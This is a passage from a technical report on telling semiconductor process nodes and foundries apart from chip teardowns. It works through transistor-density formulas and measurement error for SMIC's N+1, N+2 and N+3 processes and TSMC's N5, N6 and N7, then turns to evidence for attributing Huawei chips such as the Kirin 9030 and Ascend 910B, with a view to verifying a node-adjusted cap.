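density = 0.6 × (4 / area of NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop / area of flip-flop)

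To apply this to a teardown, an analyst needs the area of both cells. Each is one cell height tall, and its width is a whole number of gate pitches. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* takes the NAND gate to be 3 gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop to have 32 transistors and a width of 19 gate pitches, a width that Intel had presented for its own cell. With g for the gate pitch and h for the cell height, the formula becomes:

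density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × g × h) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × g × h)

density = (0.800 + 0.674) / (g × h) = 1.474 / (g × h)

If g and h are in nanometres, this gives transistors per square nanometre. A square millimetre contains 10¹² square nanometres, so multiplying by 10⁶ gives millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). For N+3, g × h is 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm², so the density is 1,474,000 / 12,996 = 113.4 MTr/mm².

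| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | g × h | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | 15,876 nm² | 92.8 MTr/mm² |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 13,680 nm² | 107.7 MTr/mm² |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 12,996 nm² | 113.4 MTr/mm² |

The N+3 and N6 results match the densities that Ahmad and Wagner published, so they evidently used the same constants.

These constants assume that the process separates neighbouring cells in a row with a single diffusion break, a gap one gate pitch wide. Older processes use a double break, which is two gate pitches wide. This makes each cell one gate pitch wider, so the NAND gate has a width of 4 and the flip-flop 20, and the constant falls from 1.474 to 1.24. TSMC's N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6 but uses double breaks, so Angstronomics calculates only 90.6 MTr/mm² for it. The calculated density of N6 is 19% higher, close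 to the 18% improvement that TSMC claims. According to SemiWiki, Intel reported a benefit of about 20% from switching to single breaks on its 10nm process. A laboratory that recorded only the gate pitch and cell height could not tell N7 from N6, so it also has to note the type of break, which a gate-cut shows if it crosses the boundary between two cells. The N+2 figure above assumes single breaks, and with double breaks it would be about 78 MTr/mm².

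The calculated density also depends on the assumed width of the flip-flop, because foundries lay out large cells differently. A flip-flop 21 gate pitches wide instead of 19 would lower the density by about 4%, nearly the whole gap between N+3 and N6. For TSMC's 7nm process, SemiWiki published a figure of 101.85 MTr/mm², 12% above Angstronomics' figure. This is partly because SemiWiki used the 54 nm gate pitch that TSMC specified instead of the 57 nm found in its standard cells. The rest of the difference must come from different assumptions about the cells. Two densities are comparable only if the analysts used the same constants. The parties to a cap would have to write the constants into the agreement, and errors in them would then matter less because they would apply to everybody's chips.

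Measured density can also differ from what a foundry advertises. Using SEM images of Apple's A15 phone processor, Angstronomics measured an average gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm on TSMC's N5. The formula gives 137.6 MTr/mm², which is 1.52 times the density of N7, while TSMC claims about 1.8 times. TSMC based its claim on laying out the same Arm processor core on both processes and comparing the areas, and the result depends on the target clock speed for each version. This approach is closer to how customers use a process, but an inspector can't reproduce it from a finished chip.

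### How measurement errors affect the density

Suppose a laboratory's gate pitch has a standard error of 1 nm and its cell height one of 3 nm. These are round numbers for illustration, somewhat larger than the errors of a well-calibrated microscope. If the two errors are independent, their percentages combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

error in density = √[(1/57)² + (3/228)²] = √[(1.75%)² + (1.32%)²] ≈ 2.2%

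N+3's density would then be 113.4 ± 2.5, N6's 107.7 ± 2.3 and N+2's 92.8 ± 1.8. N+3 and N+2 differ by 20.6, more than six times the combined error of 3.1, so measurement error is very unlikely to make a laboratory confuse them. N+3 and N6 differ by only 5.7, with a combined error of 3.4. If the two processes were equally dense, a gap this large would turn up in about one comparison in ten. Their M1 pitches, 38 nm and 57 nm, are much easier to tell apart.

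A scale error affects the gate pitch and the cell height together, unlike independent measurement errors. If a microscope makes everything look 1% too large, both measurements come out 1% too large and the calculated density about 2% too low. The 2.5% calibration error in Bertness's example would put the density off by about 5%. That is small compared with the 22% step from N+2 to N+3, but as large as the gap between N+3 and N6.

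A laboratory can largely avoid this problem by imaging both chips on the same microscope with the same settings. Any scale error then affects both and cancels in the ratio. Since N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, the ratio of their densities is 240 / 228 = 1.053. The 12 nm difference in cell height is nearly three times the combined error of 4.2 nm, so N+3 is probably slightly denser. An inspector would benefit from keeping chips of known origin to measure alongside each suspect one.

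The angle of the slice adds a smaller error. A cut 5 degrees off stretches the apparent pitch by 0.4%, and one 10 degrees off stretches it by 1.5%, which would turn 57 nm into 57.9 nm. Unlike random errors, this one always makes the process look less dense.

### Errors that SemiAnalysis recorded

Measuring the wrong structure can cause a much larger error than any in these calculations. SemiAnalysis's engineers accidentally cut into 406 nm memory rows. If they had mistaken these rows for logic, the formula would have given 64 MTr/mm² at a gate pitch of 57 nm, which is 44% too low and far below even N+2. Measuring the rows more precisely would not have helped, because the measurement was already accurate.

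On the G99, the laboratory measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm where it expected 40 nm. Ahmad and Wagner think that sparse wiring probably inflated the result. Designers can leave tracks empty, which increases the average distance between wires. An image 562.5 nm wide has room for about 14 tracks at 40 nm. If one middle track were empty and the analyst divided the total distance by the number of visible gaps, the result would be 43 nm. It is unclear whether this happened on the G99, but a laboratory can guard against it by looking for the smallest regular spacing in a densely wired area. The cell height is another check, since 240 nm is exactly six tracks of 40 nm but an implausible 5.6 tracks of 43 nm.

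The fin pitch of the G99 remains unexplained. Most sources list 33 nm for N7, and N6 was not supposed to change it, but SemiAnalysis found 34 nm throughout the region it sampled. A 3% scale error in all the images would explain the difference, but it would also have made a 240 nm cell height measure 247 nm, and the laboratory measured 240 nm. The fin images alone could still have a scale error, because the laboratory took them at a higher magnification and a microscope's calibration can vary with magnification. Ahmad and Wagner did not investigate further, since they wanted the G99 mainly for comparison.

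The density formula uses neither the M2 pitch nor the fin pitch, so these two problems do not affect the result for N6. They matter more when a laboratory tries to identify a process from its full set of dimensions, because a 1 nm discrepancy in fin pitch might then look like evidence of a different process.

### Different cell libraries on the same die

A foundry usually offers more than one library of standard cells for the same process. High-performance cells have more fins per transistor than high-density cells, switch faster and take up more space. Designers often use both on one die and put the high-performance cells where speed matters most, so the measured density depends on where the laboratory cuts.

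Transistor density can vary within a single die. In Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone processor made on N7, most of the logic has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, but Angstronomics gives 64 nm and 300 nm for the region containing the fastest core. With the constant for double breaks, the density is 90.6 MTr/mm² for most of the logic and 64.6 MTr/mm² for that region.

Differences between libraries can be larger than differences between nodes. TSMC's high-performance cells on N5 have a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 280 nm, which gives a density of 92.3 MTr/mm², slightly below N+2's 92.8. A laboratory that cut only into a high-performance region of an N5 chip and relied on density alone could therefore conclude that the chip was no more advanced than N+2. This error would be a serious risk for AI chips if their designers favour fast cells. Angstronomics points out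 that the average density of Nvidia's H100 AI chip is also about 92, but a whole-chip average includes memory and other circuits, so it does not show which cells the designers used.

Counting fins helps to avoid comparing high-density cells with high-performance ones. TSMC's high-density cells on N6 have two fins per transistor and its high-performance cells have three, and a fin-cut shows the number. Ahmad and Wagner found two-fin cells in both chips, so their comparison of N+3 with N6 is like for like. They found only one library in the Kirin 9030, which they attribute to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more limited design tools. An inspector examining an unfamiliar AI chip would need cuts in several blocks, including at least one where speed matters less, and should compare only cells with the same number of fins.

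The formula is harder to apply to TSMC's 3nm processes because rows of different heights can alternate within one block. A laboratory would have to average the heights of at least two neighbouring rows, since measuring only one would make the process look denser or sparser than it is.

### Agreement between laboratories

Matching pitches from two laboratories that measured the same chip independently would be better evidence than either laboratory's own estimate of its error. There is little public evidence of such agreement for N+3. SemiAnalysis's density of 113.4 MTr/mm² is 22% above N+2 and 18% below TSMC's N5, which fits the earlier finding by TechInsights that N+3 lies between N+2 and commercial 5nm. But many sets of pitches would fit that finding, and TechInsights provides its density figures only to subscribers.

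Anyone who buys both reports can compare their measurements directly. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the fin pitch, the gate pitch and the pitch of every metal layer, most of which SemiAnalysis also measured. An agreement that relied on commercial laboratories would need access to such numbers, because a statement that one chip is "less scaled" than another cannot be checked or entered into a formula.

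Pitches and cell height need to be measured because inferences from an announcement's wording can be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* inferred from the phrase "scaled extension" in TechInsights' announcement that the fin and gate pitches had barely changed since N+2. SemiAnalysis later found that the gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5%, as had the cell height.

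Forecasts made before the teardown were too optimistic. Participants in *Kirin 9030*, a forum thread started by Chen (2025), discussed a figure of 125 MTr/mm² from a post on the Chinese social network Weibo. One participant predicted a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 220 nm, which would give about 124 MTr/mm². Both lengths were within about 5% of SemiAnalysis's measurements, but both were too small, so the predicted density was 9% too high.

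A post in *Chinese semiconductor industry*, a defence forum thread, gives N+2 a gate pitch of 63 nm, which it attributes to TechInsights' teardown of the Kirin 9000s, and a cell height of 252 nm. Both figures match those calculated from SemiAnalysis's percentages. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forum post is a poor source and SemiAnalysis may have taken its N+2 figures from TechInsights. Ahmad and Wagner say they had not taken apart a Kirin 9020, the N+2 chip they mainly compare the Kirin 9030 to.

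The best public check uses TSMC's chips. Angstronomics lists a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm for N7, and SemiAnalysis measured the same values on N6, which inherited N7's dimensions. That suggests SemiAnalysis's scale is right to within about 1%, at least in those images. But the engineers knew which process they were looking at and what others had found. Analysts who expect 57 nm may check a measurement of 59 nm more carefully than one of 57 nm.

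Dixson and colleagues point out that laboratories using the same method commonly differ by more than their own error estimates allow. They call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty" and list analysts' judgement, differences between instruments and differences between laboratories among its causes. In their example, a statistical model that assumed the results were consistent understated the total error by up to a factor of five. They studied line widths. Pitch measurements should be less affected because errors at the edges cancel, but differences in scale and in the choice of where to cut would remain.

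Before inspectors rely on these measurements, they could test how much laboratories disagree. Several laboratories would receive chips from known processes, with the markings removed, and report the pitches and cell heights without knowing the expected values. The spread of their results would give a realistic error for the density formula, in place of the assumed 1 nm and 3 nm. NIST ran a similar study of magnification on 49 microscopes more than thirty years ago and kept the participants anonymous.

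## Deciding which node the measurements amount to

An analyst identifies the node by comparing the measurements with a reference library, a collection of dimensions and images from chips whose process is known. TechInsights says in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* that its library is the largest.

If the library already contains the process, the analyst only has to find a match. When Huawei launched a folding laptop in May 2025, rumours spread that its Kirin X90 processor was SMIC's first 5nm chip. *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (TechInsights, 2025) identified the process as N+2, which TechInsights had first found in the Kirin 9000s almost two years earlier.

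A new process has no match among known ones, so the analyst has to decide which known generation it most resembles. Some of its dimensions may be closer to one generation and the rest closer to another. This happened with all three of SMIC's 7nm-class processes, so the node label each received depended partly on which dimensions the analyst gave priority.

### N+1: 10nm pitches and 7nm density

TechInsights found the N+1 process in the MinerVa, a chip built only to mine Bitcoin. Jones compared it with TSMC's and Samsung's processes, but withheld the exact pitches because TechInsights sells that data.

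| Feature of N+1 | Comparison | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Larger than on TSMC's 10nm | 10nm or older |
| Gate pitch and M2 pitch | Same as on TSMC's 10nm | 10nm |
| Cell height of 6 tracks | 8.25 on TSMC's 10nm and 8.75 on Samsung's; TSMC reached 6 at 7nm, Samsung at 5nm | 7nm or newer |
| Single diffusion break | Samsung's 10nm and 5nm; TSMC's second-generation 7nm | Unclear |
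| Density of 89 MTr/mm² | Very similar to TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes | 7nm |

The case for calling N+1 a 10nm process is that small pitches are hard to manufacture, and SMIC had not achieved any smaller than those of TSMC's 10nm process. Jones read the large gate pitch as a sign of difficulty. Each gate pitch has to fit a gate, a metal contact and the insulation between them. A shorter gate leaks more current, a narrower contact has more resistance, and thinner insulation allows more electrical interference between the gate and contact. A foundry that has not solved these problems can leave the pitch larger to get acceptable performance. The journalist Peter Clarke had already argued in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry generally considered SMIC's "near-7nm" process closer to 10nm.

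The case for 7nm is that N+1 is much denser than TSMC's 10nm, although their gate and M2 pitches are identical. Cutting the cell height from 8.25 tracks to 6 raises density by a factor of 8.25 / 6 = 1.375. Switching from double to single diffusion breaks raises it by a further factor of 1.19, using the constants in the density formula. Together, these changes make N+1 about 1.63 times as dense. That is more than the full-generation gain from TSMC's N7 to N5, which is 1.52 times by the same formula.

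TechInsights used this argument in its follow-up analysis, grouping N+1 with the 7nm-class processes of TSMC, Samsung and Intel based on the height and width of its standard cells. In *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, Clarke objected that the public documents omitted the M1 pitch, which he considered one of the key parameters of a process. The complaint about transparency was fair, but the missing number would probably not have changed the result. M1 pitch is not used to calculate a cell's area. It was 42 nm on SMIC's next process, N+2, compared with 57 nm on TSMC's N6, so if N+1's was similar to N+2's, including it would have made SMIC look more advanced.

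The lack of evidence about memory was a more serious gap. TechInsights' first announcement, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, said only that SMIC "appears to have used" 7nm technology and might be on the way to a "true 7nm process" with both logic and memory cells scaled down. A trade news item, *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, quotes TechInsights as saying that the definition of true 7nm requires both. Bitcoin miners need little memory, so the MinerVa could show that SMIC made compact logic but not that it could make compact memory. The follow-up dropped these qualifications and classed the process by its logic cells. A year later, Liang still called N+1 a "pseudo 7nm" process in *TechInsights confirms Huawei's SoC made by SMIC N+2 7nm node*.

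The label also depends on whose processes define each class. Angstronomics calculates a density of 100.3 MTr/mm² for the densest cells on Intel's 10nm process, more than N+1's 89. If Intel's names defined the classes, N+1 would not qualify as 10nm. An agreement would have to list its reference processes by foundry and name, because "7nm" alone is too vague.

### Layout techniques that raise density

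N+1 reached its density partly through changes in cell layout. The industry calls this approach design-technology co-optimisation, because cell designers and process engineers have to work out the changes together. These changes can greatly increase density without reducing any pitch, so a laboratory that reports only pitches will miss them.

One way to make a cell shorter is to use fewer fins per transistor. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the first FinFET processes had three or four fins per transistor, while the dense cells on N+3 and N6 have two. With fewer fins, each transistor carries less current, but a foundry can recover some of it by making the remaining fins taller. SMIC's fins on N+3 are taller and narrower than TSMC's on N6.

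Another technique, called contact over active gate, changes where the metal contact lands on the gate. Traditionally, it lands on a stretch of the gate that extends past the fins, over insulating material, at a safer distance from the source and drain contacts. Placing it directly above the fins, in the active part of the transistor, removes the need for that extra stretch and reduces the cell's height. Ahmad and Wagner saw this in their gate-cuts of N+3 but not in those of N6, so it can distinguish the two processes even though their gate pitch is the same.

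The single diffusion break makes cells narrower instead of shorter. A double break separates neighbouring cells with two unused gates, and a single break replaces these with one narrow trench of insulator that cuts through the fins. Chipmakers stretch or squeeze the silicon to speed up the current, and cutting the fins disturbs this strain. Transistors close to a break therefore behave slightly differently, and the design software has to allow for it.

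TSMC's N5 saves the same width without cutting the fins. Angstronomics explains that TSMC leaves one unused gate between two cells and wires it permanently to the power supply, so no current passes under it. The extra connection takes some cell height, which is one reason N5's cells are only 30 nm shorter than N7's. Few processes use this method, so unbroken fins between neighbouring cells would be a useful clue that a chip is N5.

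### The Kirin 9000s

TechInsights gave a short public account of how it identified the process of the Kirin 9000s in 2023. The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on N5. The difference is small, but it suggests Huawei was using a new die rather than leftover stock. Certain features on the die convinced TechInsights that SMIC had made it.

TechInsights' first laboratory results put the node between roughly 10nm and 6nm. The process was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm, but its critical dimensions (the smallest features that a process has to print accurately) were larger than those the firm had seen on 5nm chips. The firm then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lower wiring layers, and concluded that the die had "7nm features". It named the process N+2.

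The public account gives no pitches, so an outsider could not check the last step, which is also the hardest. Figures that became available later show why it is hard. N+2's gate pitch is 63 nm, and Angstronomics gives 64 nm for TSMC's 10nm and 57 nm for N7. On gate pitch alone, N+2 would be a 10nm process. But its cells are 252 nm tall, which is six of its 42 nm M2 tracks, and N7's cells are also six tracks tall. If N+2 uses single diffusion breaks, as N+1 already did, its density is 92.8 MTr/mm², about 2% above N7. The figures therefore support the 7nm verdict, but only because of the layout.

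Analysis of the Kirin 9000s also partly answered the question about memory. A phone processor needs large caches, and TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process made without EUV in which the firm had found embedded memory cells. N+2 thus had the memory that was missing from the MinerVa, an N+1 chip. It is less clear whether that memory was "scaled", since Ahmad and Wagner say N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process. An agreement that required compact memory as well as compact logic would have to set a maximum cell size.

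### The Kirin 9030

Before anyone had opened a Kirin 9030, TechInsights expected N+3 to be a 5nm process. In its June 2025 report on the laptop chip, the firm wrote that SMIC's "5nm (N+3) process node remains elusive". It changed the label after measuring the Kirin 9030 in December. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, called N+3 "a scaled extension" of N+2 and substantially less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

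A week after that verdict, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* drew on the same analysis and judged N+3 most comparable to improved 7nm processes such as TSMC's N7. The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, but readers could take them to mean different nodes.

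SemiAnalysis's measurements allow a more precise comparison. The N5 values below come from Angstronomics, except the M1 pitch, which follows from Ahmad and Wagner's statement that the N5 family has three M1 wires for every two gates.

| Dimension | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N5 | N+3 is nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 34 nm | 30–32 nm | 28 nm | neither |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm | N6 |
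| Cell height | 240 nm | 228 nm | 210 nm | N6 |
| M0 pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 28 nm | N5 |
| M1 pitch | 57 nm | 38 nm | about 34 nm | N5 |
| M2 pitch | about 40 nm | 40 nm | 35 nm | N6 |
| Density | 107.7 MTr/mm² | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 137.6 MTr/mm² | N6 |

N+3's gate pitch, M2 pitch, cell height and density all point to N6, although its two lowest wiring layers alone would suggest a 5nm-class process. Density is the most useful of these measurements for naming the node because it combines the cell's height and width with the type of diffusion break.

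Even with density, the answer depends on which processes are in the library. If it contained only N7, at 90.6 MTr/mm², and N5, N+3 would fall almost exactly halfway between them. N+3 is 22.8 MTr/mm² above N7 and 24.2 below N5, so N7 is slightly nearer, though a 2% measurement error could reverse that. In percentage terms, N5 is nearer, because N+3 is 25% denser than N7 while N5 is only 21% denser than N+3. Adding N6, a refinement of N7, resolves the problem because N+3 is only 5% denser than N6.

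The comparison with N+2 also supports TechInsights' choice of the word "extension". N+3 is 22% denser than N+2, which is less than half the 52% gain from N7 to N5. Jones anticipated such a process in 2022, when he suggested that SMIC could shrink its pitches to match N7 while keeping its 6-track cells and single breaks. He said the result would be "a second generation 7nm or even 6nm process". N+3 has the same gate and M2 pitches as N7, with single breaks and 5.7-track cells. It reached the market about two years later than he thought reasonable.

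A workable rule would be to calculate the density of the densest logic on the die with a fixed formula, then assign the process to the reference process closest in density among those whose cells have the same number of fins. The agreement would have to specify whether closeness is measured as a difference or a ratio, and list intermediate processes such as N6. By this rule, N+1 and N+2 are equivalent to N7, and N+3 to N6. If two references were equally close within the measurement error, the laboratory should report both. The individual pitches would still help identify a process already in the library, since two foundries are unlikely to arrive independently at the same value for every pitch.

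### Why a single number misleads

Ahmad and Wagner gave their teardown a deliberately provocative title, asking whether N+3 has a smaller metal pitch than 18A, Intel's newest process. It does, with M0 wires 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Panther Lake, a PC processor that Intel makes on 18A. Judging the node by the tightest wires alone would therefore put SMIC ahead of Intel, even though 18A is several generations ahead of anything SMIC makes.

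N+3 is nevertheless 38% less dense than 18A's high-density cells, which implies a density of about 180 MTr/mm² for those cells. The comparison mixes two cell libraries, since Panther Lake's 36 nm pitch comes from Intel's heavy use of high-performance cells, and 18A can support 32 nm. But Ahmad and Wagner put the high-performance cells at about 164 MTr/mm², so N+3 is still about 30% less dense than those.

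N+3 has a smaller metal pitch than 18A partly because each row of its cells has wide power rails in M0, which take up space that signals could use. Intel moved the power supply of 18A to the back of the die, so the wires on the front carry only signals and can be farther apart. 18A also has a different transistor, with gates that surround the channel on all sides instead of wrapping over a fin, as Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out.

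SMIC also used much of its tighter M0 pitch to fit an extra wire into each cell rather than to increase density. N+3 has five M0 wires between the power rails of each cell, while N+2 and N6 have four. The fifth wire makes it easier to connect the transistors inside the cell, but it takes up height, so N+3's cells are only 5% shorter than N6's even though its M0 pitch is 19% smaller.

Density figures can also mislead if nobody says how they were calculated. Huawei gives a density of 155 MTr/mm² for the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro, a figure that also appears in TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip, debuts new Mate XT 2* (2026). That is 37% higher than the 113.4 that the standard formula gives for N+3, and higher than the 137.6 for N5. Huawei must be calculating density differently. Anyone who compared its figure with Angstronomics' figure for N5 would wrongly conclude that SMIC had overtaken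 TSMC's 5nm.

### Processes with the same pitches

Pitches alone cannot distinguish TSMC's N7 from N6. The type of diffusion break normally can, but it depends on the layout of the cells, so a chip made on N6 with cells carried over unchanged from N7 would have N7's type of break.

A very small difference in one pitch would not be enough to distinguish sister processes either, as SemiAnalysis's unexplained 1 nm discrepancy in the fin pitch of N6 shows. To find a real difference, a laboratory would probably have to image samples of both processes itself and compare their materials or the shapes of their structures.

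Some of these confusions are harmless under a density-based rule. An N6 die with N7's cells would have N7's density, so confusing the two would not change how much logic the inspector attributed to the die. The error would matter if the agreement assigned weights by process name.

### What line widths reveal about multi-patterning

Laboratories can often infer how many rounds of patterning a foundry used, because each round leaves small, regular differences in width. Suppose a foundry wants wires 20 nm wide at a pitch of 40 nm. It prints lines 20 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm, coats their sides with 20 nm of film and removes the lines, leaving walls of film. Metal later fills the gaps between the walls. Every second gap is where a line was, so it has the line's width of 20 nm. The gaps in between are also 20 nm, because 80 − 20 − 2 × 20 = 20.

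If the printed lines are 1 nm too wide, the first set of gaps grows to 21 nm and the second shrinks to 19 nm. The finished wires then alternate between wide and narrow across the whole chip. A second round of patterning adds more errors, and the widths repeat every four wires instead of every two. Wires from a single exposure also vary in width, but that variation isn't expected to follow either pattern.

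On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found four groups of wire widths on M0, which they summarise as wires alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm. They read this as quadruple patterning. M1 and M2 had two groups, which fits double patterning. Errors in locating the edges affect all the wires about equally, so the 2.5 nm difference is more reliable than either width. The pitches also support these interpretations, since only M0's is too tight for a single round of doubling with DUV.

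Regularly alternating widths are good evidence of multi-patterning, but uniform widths do not prove a single exposure, because a foundry that controlled every step perfectly would produce uniform widths with any method.

The fins are harder to interpret. In the processor cores, the distance between pairs of fins alternates between 78 and 88 nm. This could come from doubling a pattern with two different spacings, but Ahmad and Wagner consider that unusually complicated. They concluded that one 128 nm pattern, quartered to 32 nm, could account for both these distances and the longer sequence of fins in the memory, if SMIC then removed the fins it did not need. On an even 32 nm grid, however, the pairs would be 64 or 96 nm apart. The grid would have to be quite uneven to give 78 and 88 nm, so this reconstruction is less certain than the one for the wires.

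### Whether a layer was printed with EUV

An EUV-printed layer in a Chinese chip would mean that China had obtained or built an EUV machine, but teardown cannot directly establish whether a chip has such a layer. Jason Abt explains for TechInsights, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, that analysis shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the specific tools that made it. Ahmad and Wagner are similarly careful, distinguishing double from quadruple patterning but not assigning any layer to EUV, even on N6, where TSMC is known to use it.

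Analysts who say that SMIC's processes do not use EUV are relying partly on information from outside the laboratory. Jones concluded that N+1 had no EUV layers because the United States had blocked EUV machines from reaching China. The conclusion is very likely right, but an inspector could not use it to check whether the export controls had worked, because Jones assumed that they had.

The four regular groups of widths on N+3's M0 are some independent evidence, because a single EUV exposure would not produce them. A foundry with EUV could also print lines 65 nm apart and double their number to reach 32.5 nm spacing, but that would normally give two groups. Four groups fit two rounds of doubling from a 130 nm pattern, which DUV machines can print easily. However, the pattern on M0 is little evidence of how the many other layers were made, such as the vertical connections between wires. TechInsights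 has since published, for its subscribers, a reconstruction of the complete N+3 mask set and the patterning technique for each layer. Such a reconstruction also has to be inferred from the finished structures.

Image sharpness may also help show whether a layer was printed with EUV or with several DUV masks. When TSMC presented its 5nm process, it showed what looked like the same wiring layer printed with five DUV masks and with a single EUV mask. The semiconductor analyst Dick James noted that the EUV pattern was "quite a bit sharper". But TSMC had made both versions and could compare them. A laboratory examining N+3 has only the finished chip, and a blurred corner could come from multi-patterning, a poorly controlled etching step or the laboratory's own sample preparation.

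## Identifying the foundry

Different foundries can reach nearly the same density, so a node label does not identify the company that made a chip. SMIC's N+3, for example, is only 5% denser than TSMC's N6. Under a node-adjusted cap, dies from the two processes would carry almost the same weight but count towards different countries' totals. To identify the foundry, a laboratory mostly compares small details of the chip with those of chips whose origin it already knows.

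### Ranking the evidence by how hard it is to fake

A party that had used up its allowance might want its dies to look foreign-made, so an inspector should give more weight to features that are hard to alter. But some of these features are poor evidence of which foundry made a die.

| Evidence | What a forger would have to do | How well it separates foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Package text and date code | Print new text | Poorly, since it mostly concerns packaging |
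| Die marking | Change one mask | Poorly, since the designer chooses it |
| Edge structures and fill patterns | Change masks in many layers, but not the circuits | Well, with reference chips to compare |
| Standard-cell and memory-cell layouts | Redraw the cells and lay out the chip again | Well, unless two foundries share a library |
| Ratio of M1 to gate pitch | Redraw every cell and change how the foundry prints M1 | Separates SMIC's N+2 and N+3 from TSMC's N6, but not from N7+ or N5 |
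| Fin shape and materials | Change the manufacturing steps and risk more defective chips | Potentially very well, but only with reference samples |

The edge of a die can carry traces of the foundry that made it. Foundries put test structures and alignment marks in the narrow lanes between dies. Sawing destroys most of these, but fragments can survive. Just inside the edge is a seal ring, a wall of stacked metal that keeps out cracks and moisture and is usually built to the foundry's own rules. Those rules also tend to determine the size and arrangement of fill patterns, the small dummy pieces of metal placed in the empty areas of each wiring layer to help the wafer polish evenly. A foundry could change all of these features without affecting how the chip works, so they are convincing evidence only if nobody had a reason to disguise them.

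Cell layouts are harder to imitate because the whole chip depends on them. Memory cells are especially useful for identifying the foundry, since foundries optimise them under rules that ordinary logic does not follow. Their layout is more informative than their size. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest memory cell on SMIC's N+3 is only slightly smaller than TSMC's on N7 and N6, so area alone could suggest the wrong company.

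A gate-cut shows the ratio of M1 wires to gates, which is 3:2 on SMIC's N+2 and N+3 and 1:1 on N6. A 1:1 ratio would be strong evidence against N+2 and N+3. A 3:2 ratio would be only weak evidence for them, because Ahmad and Wagner also list it for TSMC's N7+, N5 family and first 3nm process, for Intel's 10nm, and for Samsung's current 4nm and 3nm families. According to TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*, TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 on N7+, which was TSMC's first process with EUV and had Huawei as its only customer. An inspector who relied on this ratio could therefore mistake an Ascend die from N7+ for one from SMIC.

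Matching upper wiring can also be misleading evidence of a shared foundry, because designers choose much of it to suit each chip. The two top layers of SMIC's N+3 have the same pitches as on N+2, 1,920 nm and 4,600 nm, but the N+2 and N+3 phone chips that laboratories have examined both come from Huawei. The match could reflect Huawei's preferences as much as SMIC's.

Fin shape and materials result from many etching, coating and heating steps that a foundry has tuned over years. Changing those steps to disguise a chip's origin could ruin a large share of the foundry's output. N+3's fins are taller and narrower than N6's, and their tops are less rounded (a radius of about 2 nm, compared with 2.8 nm). Ahmad and Wagner also found that the trenches holding N+3's M0 wires narrow more towards the bottom than those for M1 and M2. Such features could distinguish two processes with identical pitches,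 but an inspector would need to know how much fin shape varies within one foundry before treating a difference as a sign of another foundry.

### The Kirin 9006C

TechInsights took apart Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made its 5nm processor, the Kirin 9006C, in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2024). Huawei had released the laptop a few months after SMIC's 7nm-class Kirin 9000s appeared in a phone, which led observers to speculate that SMIC had already reached 5nm.

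The package marking gave mixed clues. 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* reports that it ends in "2035-CN". The number means week 35 of 2020, the last week of August, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. On the original Kirin 9000, made on TSMC's N5, the date is followed by "TW" for Taiwan. The "CN" probably shows only that a company in China packaged the die, but anyone who took it for the place of manufacture would have seen it as support for the rumour about SMIC. The date suggests TSMC, since SMIC is very unlikely to have had a 5nm process in 2020, although a false date code would be easy to print.

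The die gave better evidence. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die had the same wiring stack and process node as the Kirin 9000, and attributes it to TSMC "with high confidence". SMIC would have had to reproduce the dimensions of TSMC's N5 layer by layer to get the same result. The Kirin 9000 was an unusually good reference because its origin was known and its design was apparently the same.

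### The Ascend 910B and 910C

Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910B, was harder to attribute because its design was new. It appeared in 2022, two years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei published no official documentation for it, and most observers assumed that SMIC made it.

Die photographs published in 2024 seemed to support claims that SMIC made Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* presented images by Kurnalsalts, an independent chip photographer, and described the 910B as allegedly made on SMIC's N+1 process. The computing die measured 665.61 mm², 46% more than the original Ascend 910's 456.25 mm², although it appeared to have only 25 processor cores instead of 32. Tom's Hardware reasoned that either SMIC's process was much less dense than TSMC's or Huawei had greatly enlarged the cores, and it considered the second explanation unlikely.

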